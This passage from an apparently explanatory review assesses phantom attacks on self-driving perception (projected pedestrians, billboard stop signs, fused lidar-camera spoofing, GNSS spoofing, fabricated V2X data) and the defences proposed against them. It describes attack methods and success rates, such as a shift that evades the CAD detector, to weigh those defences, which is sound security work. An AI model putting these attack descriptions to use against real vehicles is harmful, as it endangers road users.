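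The detector accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms, or 85.5%. It accepted 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians. A phantom counted as accepted only if the detector gave it the correct label, a confidence score above 0.5 and a box that overlapped its intended position.

The study does not show how much the camera data contributed. Its detector uses PointPillars, a network designed for lidar points alone. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that adds image features to the points, but they report no test with only the false points or only the false image. A detector that used only the lidar points could have produced the same result. In one illustration, they attribute the detection of a false pedestrian to the injected lidar points.

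The phantoms also came from a library of real cars and pedestrians recorded in other KITTI scenes. The 85.5% may therefore mainly measure how often the detector recognises a real object's points pasted into a different scene. Running the same 400 scenes with only the false points would show whether the image patch mattered. If the rate stayed near 85%, the experiment would be evidence about lidar rather than fusion.

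Khan and Hasan describe the confidence scores as well above typical thresholds. That is reasonable for the cars, whose scores averaged 0.75, but not for the pedestrians, whose scores averaged 0.56 against a minimum of 0.5. The median pedestrian score was also 0.56, so a planner that ignored scores below 0.6 would have dropped more than half of the accepted pedestrians.

The researchers in this study altered recorded data to imitate the result of an infrared projection and false lidar signals, without carrying out a physical attack. They acknowledge that the simulation omits sensor noise, changing light and timing errors. On a road, the attacker would need a view of both sensors and an estimate of how the car aligns them. Both signals would have to arrive within the same processing cycle and follow the car's movement. At 20 m, an angular error of one degree would put the two halves of the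 phantom 35 cm apart.

The general warning holds even without the 85.5% figure. A check that tests only whether two sensors agree will accept a false object if an attacker makes both of them detect it. It is still unclear how often anyone could do this to a moving car.

### Consistency over time

A cross-check can also compare an obstacle's claimed distance with how the scene moves in the camera image. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tracks small, distinctive points, such as corners and edges, from frame to frame. To test an obstacle, the software assigns the claimed distance to the points inside the obstacle's rectangle, predicts where they should appear next, and compares the prediction with the new image.

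If a detector places an obstacle 10 m ahead but the rectangle shows a kerb 40 m away, the points will move only about a quarter as far as predicted. PhyScout combines such differences into an error score and reports an attack when the score exceeds 10.

Xu and colleagues tested this in CARLA with Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system. They inserted a false obstacle into the messages that Apollo uses for detected objects, and the simulated car braked. PhyScout's error score immediately rose above the threshold. PhyScout detected attacks within 100 ms and ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, so it would not use graphics hardware that the car's neural networks need.

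The test is good evidence that PhyScout detects false data from another sensor, but weaker evidence that it detects pictures, because the camera image showed only the real background and no phantom. A picture on a billboard has corners and edges that move in the camera image as they should for an object at the billboard's distance. If the car estimates that distance correctly, PhyScout should find no conflict. A figure projected along the road is easier to catch because its feet and head are at different distances.

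PhyScout uses a single camera as its reference, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness. They also exclude very dim light and heavy fog, which leaves out some of the dark roads where projected pedestrians are most visible.

The threshold needs more testing as well. The researchers chose it by comparing normal and attacked runs in five scenarios, each repeated five times. Even if the 25 normal runs were independent and caused no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11% per run at 95% confidence. The researchers also tested PhyScout on a physical vehicle and report that it remained robust.

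PhyScout reports a hiding attack when the detector loses an obstacle but the obstacle's points are still in the image where the software predicts them, because the obstacle is probably still there. When a split-second phantom disappears, its points disappear too. A car that deletes vanished signs from its memory could use this difference to keep a real sign that its detector has briefly missed, though not one hidden by a lorry.

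Another approach, presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, is PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label, taking into account the speed of the driver's own car. It caught 99% of attacks designed with knowledge of the defence and wrongly flagged 5% of real objects. At that rate, a car that meets 1,000 objects a day would raise 50 false alarms. A projected pedestrian who seems to stand still would also give the software little unusual movement to detect.

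### What a second sensor costs the attacker and the car

Lidar makes it much harder to attack a car with a projected pedestrian, provided that the software checks for a solid object where the camera detects a person. The attacker must then also fool the lidar, at the same place and time, and keep the two false detections aligned as the car approaches. If a projection fools the camera 90% of the time and a separate attack fools the lidar 20% of the time, both succeed together 18% of the time, assuming independence. The need to keep them aligned should lower this further.

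Checking the camera against other sensors helps much less with signs. A billboard showing a stop sign is a solid panel that returns a real echo, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one unless the software checks the echo's strength or compares the panel's size with that of a normal sign. In either case, radar makes the attack only slightly harder if the software, for good reason, brakes for pedestrians that the radar has not detected.

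This protection can also make the car miss real hazards. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 camera detections were real pedestrians and 50 were false. If a lidar check correctly rejected 99% of the false detections and wrongly rejected one in 1,000 real pedestrians, it would prevent 49.5 cases of false braking but miss 0.95 real pedestrians on average. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as harmful as false braking, the check would add as much harm as about 94 cases of false braking, more than the 49.5 it would prevent.

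Even this accurate check would do more harm than good if it could reject pedestrian detections outright. The harm and benefit would be equal at about one wrong rejection in 1,900. A graded response would make a mistake less harmful, and a carmaker could justify a less cautious rule at a place where many cars have already braked for nothing.

A lidar check that can reject objects makes hiding attacks easier, as does any rule that requires two sensors to agree. Zhang and colleagues cite a physical attack that removed objects from lidar data at distances down to 5 m on some equipment, though it worked less well at shorter range. Keeping the object when echoes are missing helps, but an attacker could still make the space look empty by replacing the missing echoes with more distant ones.

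The cost of checking a camera against another sensor depends on which sensors the car already has. One maker had brought the price of a lidar down to $500 by 2020. At that price, adding one to each of a million cars would cost $500 million, before installation, calibration and extra computing. A second camera for stereo vision is cheaper but shares more of the first camera's weaknesses than a lidar does. If the car already has radar, comparing the camera with it needs no new hardware but still needs engineering and testing.

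False braking for shadows may justify that expense better than attacks do, because it is more common. Lidar could help with both, since neither a shadow nor a projected figure has a solid body for it to detect. Using lidar only to check the camera's detections would avoid adding the lidar's own false alarms, but it would not protect the car from hazards that the camera misses.

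## Checking against maps, other vehicles and road infrastructure

No sensor on the car, not even lidar, can measure whether a stop sign belongs where the camera detects it. That information has to come from outside the car, such as from a map, the road authority or other vehicles.

A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) might approach a hacked billboard that shows a stop sign for half a second, and later reach roadworks where a crew has put up a real temporary stop sign. The car's camera would detect both signs, but its map would contain neither.

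### Looking up a sign in a map

In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues proposed that a navigation app such as Waze could map every traffic sign, so that a driver-assistance system could check the camera's detections against the database. The check would have four steps:

1. Estimate the car's position and heading from satellite signals, wheel speeds and known landmarks.
2. Add the camera's estimate of the distance and direction to the sign, which gives the sign's position.
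3. Search the map for a sign of the same type, facing the same way, within a set tolerance.
4. Report a match, a different sign or no entry, together with the date of the record.

If the typical errors are 3 m for the car's position, 3 m for the camera's distance estimate and 1 m for the map, the combined error is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 m. Three times that gives a tolerance of 13 m. A phantom stop sign within 13 m of a real one would match the map, but the car has to stop there anyway.

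Looking up a road sign in a map takes almost no time, and a map stored in the car works without a phone signal. But the map has no entry for either a fake sign on a billboard or a real temporary sign at roadworks, so the lookup can't distinguish between them.

Suppose the map lists 99% of real stop signs, and 1% of the camera's stop-sign detections are false, caused by logos, advertisements or attacks. Out of a million detections, 990,000 are of real signs, and 9,900 of those signs are missing from the map. The other 10,000 detections are false, and none is on the map. If a car ignored every unlisted sign, about half the signs it ignored would be real. The map could omit only about one real sign in 10,000 if an unlisted sign were to have less than a 1% chance of being real.

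Checking signs against a map is riskier at roadworks, because maps are most likely to lack temporary signs and people may be working in the road. If a sign is missing from the map, the system has good reason to alert the driver, slow gently and look for cones or barriers, but not to drive on as if there were no sign.

A map could provide better evidence if it also recorded the locations of digital billboards. A stop sign that appears at one of those locations would then be more suspect than the crew's sign. The map can also help against attacks that hide signs, because the car can warn the driver about a listed sign that the camera missed. But if the road authority has removed that sign since the map was updated, the car may warn the driver or even stop unnecessarily.

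### Keeping the map current

*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) lists roadworks, new infrastructure and changed speed limits among the reasons sign maps need updating. Cars can report the changes they detect, but this takes time. If the map adds a sign after five reports and 1% of passing cars contribute, a new sign appears on the map after about six hours on a road with 2,000 cars a day, but after ten days on a road with 50. The roadworks may be over by then.

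According to the same study, poles and billboards can cause false sign detections, so crowdsourcing could add a phantom to the map. Suppose the hacked billboard shows its stop sign to one car in eight, while nine cars in ten detect a real sign. Out of 40 contributing cars, about five would report the phantom and 36 the real sign. A rule that requires five reports would accept both, while one that requires reports from at least half the passing cars would accept only the real sign, provided that cars also report when they detect nothing. Neither rule would exclude a printed advertisement that every car mistakes for a real sign.

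### Lost and false positions

A map check depends on knowing where the car is. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jamming, which masks satellite signals with noise, from spoofing, which replaces them with fake ones. Jamming is the easier problem because the car can detect the loss of signal and treat the map check as unavailable. Spoofing can make the car check the wrong place on the map, so that a real stop sign seems to be missing from it.

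*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a model that processes both images and text to detect faked satellite positions. The model checks whether the front camera's images and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn fit the manoeuvre implied by those positions. To test it on unfamiliar roads, the team recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and altered the recorded positions to imitate wrong turns, a frozen position and slow drift while the car was standing still.

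These are changes to recorded data, not counterfeit radio signals. The method would probably also miss a constant 30 m error along a straight road, because the car would seem to make the same manoeuvres. An error of that size is more than enough to stop a real sign from matching its map entry.

### Signs with a digital signature

The remedy that Nassi and colleagues considered most effective in *MobilBye* is a QR code on each sign, though they report no test of it. The code contains the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature, which works as follows:

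1. The road authority writes a message, such as "stop sign, at these coordinates, valid until this date".
2. Its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message.
3. The software combines the hash with a secret private key to produce the signature.
4. The car computes the hash again and uses the authority's public key to test whether the signature fits.

In symbols:

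signature = Sign(private key, hash(message))

Verify(public key, hash(message), signature) = valid or invalid

Anyone can run this test, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it. The car must also verify that the public key belongs to the road authority. It does this using a certificate, which is a message signed by an organisation the car already trusts. The certificate names the key's holder and states what the holder may announce and when the permission expires. The organisation can revoke the certificate if someone steals a crew's equipment, but a car that hasn't received the revocation will still accept it.

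An attacker can copy a valid code and display it elsewhere without the private key, which is called a replay. The signature remains valid, so the car has to compare the coordinates in the message with its own position. *MobilBye* therefore lists false satellite positions as the method's weakness.

In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues object that counterfeit physical signs would defeat QR codes. This is true of plain codes, but if a code contains the sign's coordinates and is digitally signed, a forger cannot change them without invalidating the signature. A copied code would work only near the original sign, unless the attacker also falsified the car's position.

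It is harder to prevent someone from reusing a printed code later than a radio message. A printed code taken from finished roadworks stays valid until its expiry date. A radio transmitter can include the current time in every message, so the car can reject any message that is more than, say, one second old or that it has already received.

The QR code also has to be legible from far enough away. A typical 64-byte signature and the sign's details need a code about 41 squares wide. If the camera needs two pixels per square, the code must appear 82 pixels wide. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels could read a 30 cm code from 1,000 × 0.3 / 82, or about 3.7 m. A car at 14 m/s needs 14 m to stop, even with hard braking. A camera with four times the focal length could read the code from just under 15 m, which is barely enough.

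Radio reaches much further. *PHANTOM* assumes a range of 300 m for roadside units, which would give the same car about 21 seconds' notice. But unlike printed codes, transmitters need power and maintenance.

The hacked billboard would have no valid message for its stop sign. The roadworks sign would have one only if the crew had the equipment. *bAdvertisement* suggests that cars could ignore signs without a code, but they would then ignore most real signs until a country had replaced nearly all of them.

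A roadside unit could instead broadcast a digitally signed list of every sign on a stretch of road, with the time of the last change. If a complete, current list doesn't include a stop sign that the car has detected, that is much better evidence of a phantom than receiving no message, which could mean that the signal was lost. This would work only if crews registered temporary signs before putting them up.

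### Valid messages with false contents

A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. Pesé, Tabaddor and colleagues point out in *CARdea* that credentials keep outsiders off the network but do not stop a compromised vehicle that holds valid ones.

One program checks basic safety messages, in which cars broadcast their position, speed and acceleration every 100 ms. If the reported position moves 2 m between two messages, the speed should be 2 / 0.1 = 20 m/s, so a reported speed of 5 m/s would be suspicious. A quick statistical check in the car decides the clear cases, and a machine-learning model on a more powerful computer handles the rest.

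In 108 hours of simulated traffic, CARdea achieved an average true positive rate of 95.35% and a false positive rate of 0.55% across seven types of attack. The in-car check took about 0.10 ms on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, inexpensive computer. If the false positive rate applies to groups of ten messages, a car with 20 others around it would wrongly flag one group about every nine seconds. That rate is probably acceptable if the car only discards the flagged messages, but not if it alerts the driver each time.

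CARdea may miss an attack that falsifies position, speed and acceleration consistently. Pesé and colleagues also exclude bogus traffic warnings, because judging them requires context, so CARdea would not detect a false announcement of a stop sign. It also would not flag messages from a car that has just braked for a phantom, since all three values in those messages are correct.

### How one deceived car affects its neighbours

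*PHANTOM* simulated this kind of honest mistake. A car that detects a painted vehicle brakes hard and sends emergency messages to every vehicle within 300 m, ten a second instead of the usual one. The team measured the peak age of information, or how old safety information becomes before an update replaces it. With 60 vehicles, it rose 68%, from 170 to 287 ms. With 120 vehicles, it rose 89%, to 321 ms.

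A car at 20 m/s travels about 3 m in the extra 151 ms. That could matter in an emergency, but it only weakly supports *PHANTOM*'s claim that a single pattern can make a whole network unsafe. The assumed message rate also makes the effect look larger. Pesé and colleagues give ten messages a second as the normal rate, and emergency messages sent at that rate would add little traffic to such a network.

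The false warning may do more harm than the congestion, because surrounding vehicles in the scenario also brake or change their route, and one phantom then affects cars that never came near it. *PHANTOM* suggests that vehicles and roadside units could agree on a hazard before passing on the warning, but this would also delay warnings about real hazards.

### Sharing what the sensors detect

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share their sensor data so that a car can receive information about objects its own sensors cannot detect. The European standards body ETSI defines a collective perception message in TS 103 324. The message lists objects with their positions and speeds, and has fields for the sensors that detected them and the area those sensors cover. SAE J3224 covers sensor sharing in the United States.

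The extra fields help identify phantoms. A neighbouring car's message may leave out a pedestrian because a lorry is blocking the car's view. But if the message also shows that the car's lidar had a clear view of the spot, the omission is good evidence that nobody is there.

Signs are harder to check against other cars' reports because those cars' cameras may also misclassify the stop sign on the billboard as real. Agreement between similar cameras at the same moment is therefore weak evidence that a sign is real. Comparing reports from different times is more useful because the phantom appears for only half a second.

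| Source | Stop sign on the billboard | Temporary stop sign at roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Map | No entry | No entry |
| Signed message | None | One, if the crew has a transmitter |
| Other vehicles | A few detect it, but most pass the same panel without detecting it | Nearly all detect it |

A car cannot use maps, other vehicles or road infrastructure to tell a real roadworks sign from a phantom if the road crew has no transmitter and no equipped vehicle has passed recently. The car should then treat the sign as real, because a needless stop usually does less harm than driving into roadworks.

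### False objects in shared data

Shared data also give an attacker a new way to create false objects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested this in simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars, one of them under the attacker's control. The victim's car detected a false vehicle in 86% of the scenarios when the cars shared raw lidar points, 90% when they shared partly processed data, and 98.7% when they shared finished lists of objects. The criterion for success was lenient, because any overlap between the false vehicle's box and its intended position counted.

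The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and used the recordings to emulate attacks on Apollo, the open-source driving system. In one scenario, a false vehicle appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the victim's car to let the false vehicle pass.

The team's defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), compares simple maps from several cars. Each car divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown space and sends the result, about 10 KB, to the others. After correcting for movement between measurements, the receiving car looks for

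conflict = area one car marks as occupied ∩ area another car marks as free

It then looks for detected objects in free space and for occupied areas where it has detected no object. This should also expose a projected pedestrian if at least one car's lidar has a clear view.

According to the paper's summary, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. The detailed simulation results for the team's own attacks are lower, at 81% to 84%. False pedestrians are especially hard to detect because a small object creates a conflict not much larger than ordinary errors in the maps. CAD caught 78.4% of them but had a false positive rate of 14.5% (the paper prints these two figures under each other's labels). The whole check took 92 ms, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 1.3 m.

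CAD can check a spot only if at least one honest car can see it. In the simulations, honest cars covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim, but every scenario had several connected cars close together. Suppose five other cars have a clear view of a spot. If 5% of all cars share data, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If half of all cars share data, the chance is 97%.

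Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), two of whom had worked on CAD, later found a way around it in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*. Their attack slightly shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle instead of inventing one. If a car 4 m long appears half a metre to the side, the conflict covers about 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres, below CAD's threshold of about 2.7. An invented car of the same length and 1.8 m wide would produce a conflict of about 7 square metres.

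The small errors build up over successive frames until the victim's software predicts that the other vehicle is about to cut in. In simulated driving, these false predictions caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks. The team's own defence, which focuses on the vehicles that affect the car's next decision, detected 58% to 84% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The attacker needs a valid identity and detailed knowledge of the perception model, so the study is better evidence of a gap in published defences than of a threat to cars now on the road.

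### When the car's own detection is wrong

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) surveys other defences against dishonest participants. To find a group of neighbours without an attacker, ROBOSAC combines data from random groups and compares each result with what the car detects alone. Another method learns how well pairs of vehicles agree and gives less weight to suspicious ones.

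A defence that uses the car's own detections as its reference could fail during a phantom attack, because those detections are wrong. If the car has detected a projected pedestrian, data from honest neighbouring vehicles will contradict that detection, and the software might reject those vehicles as attackers. CAD also normally treats the car's own map of free space as correct, but that map comes from lidar, which does not detect a projection as an object.

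Reports from nearby vehicles can protect a car from phantoms only if they can override its camera, which also exposes the car to false reports. A compromise would be to let these reports reduce the braking but not cancel it.

ETSI's TS 103 759 defines how a vehicle can report suspicious messages, with evidence, to an authority that investigates misbehaviour. The sender could eventually lose its certificate. The authority would have to allow for honest cars that broadcast phantoms as real objects, or an attacker with a projector could get those cars excluded from the network.

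The Ben-Gurion researchers became less optimistic about vehicle communication over time. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues wrote that future systems would not be vulnerable to false signs because the information would travel by radio, although they expected new attacks on the radio link. By January 2020, they expected vehicle communication only to limit phantom attacks. The later view is more convincing, because cars will still need cameras to detect pedestrians who carry no transmitter.

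### Deployment in 2026

The US communications regulator adopted rules in November 2024 that move the 5.9 GHz band to cellular V2X, a form of direct radio between vehicles and roadside units. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026), which makes roadside equipment, announced the first unit certified under those rules in January 2026, almost a year after they took effect. Road agencies no longer need an experimental licence, but they still need a site licence for each installation.

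MarketsandMarkets' *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026) relays a US Department of Transportation progress report. In Arizona, Texas and Utah, the projects in the department's V2X Accelerator programme had finished two out of three tests of whether they were ready to operate.

A larger project covers 750 intersections around Phoenix, according to OmniTrust (2026), which supplies the project's security software. The system sends messages over mobile networks and direct radio, and uses IEEE 1609.2, the American standard for signing V2X messages. Its first uses are priority at traffic lights for authorised vehicles and safety messages to drivers and road workers. OmniTrust's announcement does not mention lists of signs, which a car would need in order to check the billboard.

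Europe and China are also building such systems. MarketsandMarkets expects Europe to be an early market for vehicles with direct 5G communication, mainly between 2026 and 2029. It attributes growing use in China to a programme that links vehicles, roads and cloud computing. 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*, a South Korean newspaper article, describes the United States, China and Europe as steadily preparing their infrastructure while Korea's programme has stalled.

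Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell V2X equipment or market research, and it omits the most important figure for a cross-check, the share of cars that can receive V2X messages. MarketsandMarkets values the V2X market at only $0.5 billion in 2026. In most places, a map is probably still the only outside source that a driver-assistance system can rely on for confirmation.

### Securing the billboard

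Billboard operators can prevent some phantom attacks. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues name internet-connected billboards near roads as a way to show phantoms remotely. To guard against this, operators can keep the control system off the public internet, require two-factor authentication and install security updates promptly.

Digital signatures can also help. If the screen accepts only advertisements signed by the operator, and the operator keeps the private key on a separate computer, an intruder who gains access to the screen cannot simply upload an altered file. Signatures don't help if someone alters the advertisement before the operator signs it.

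The operator could also run every frame through several sign detectors before publication. A ten-second advertisement at 30 frames a second has only 300 frames. A detector that would accept the false sign on the road will probably also accept it in the scan. Phantoms fooled every detector in the Ben-Gurion tests most of the time, so several together should miss few, although a particular car may use different software. The scan might also flag innocent advertisements that resemble signs, but a person can check them before they go on display.

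Investigators could use a log of the displayed frames, kept on another computer, to find a split-second phantom that would otherwise leave no evidence. Many countries already prohibit advertisements that drivers could mistake for traffic signs, and regulators could extend that rule to images that deceive only cameras. These measures would not stop an attacker who uses a projector or brings their own screen.
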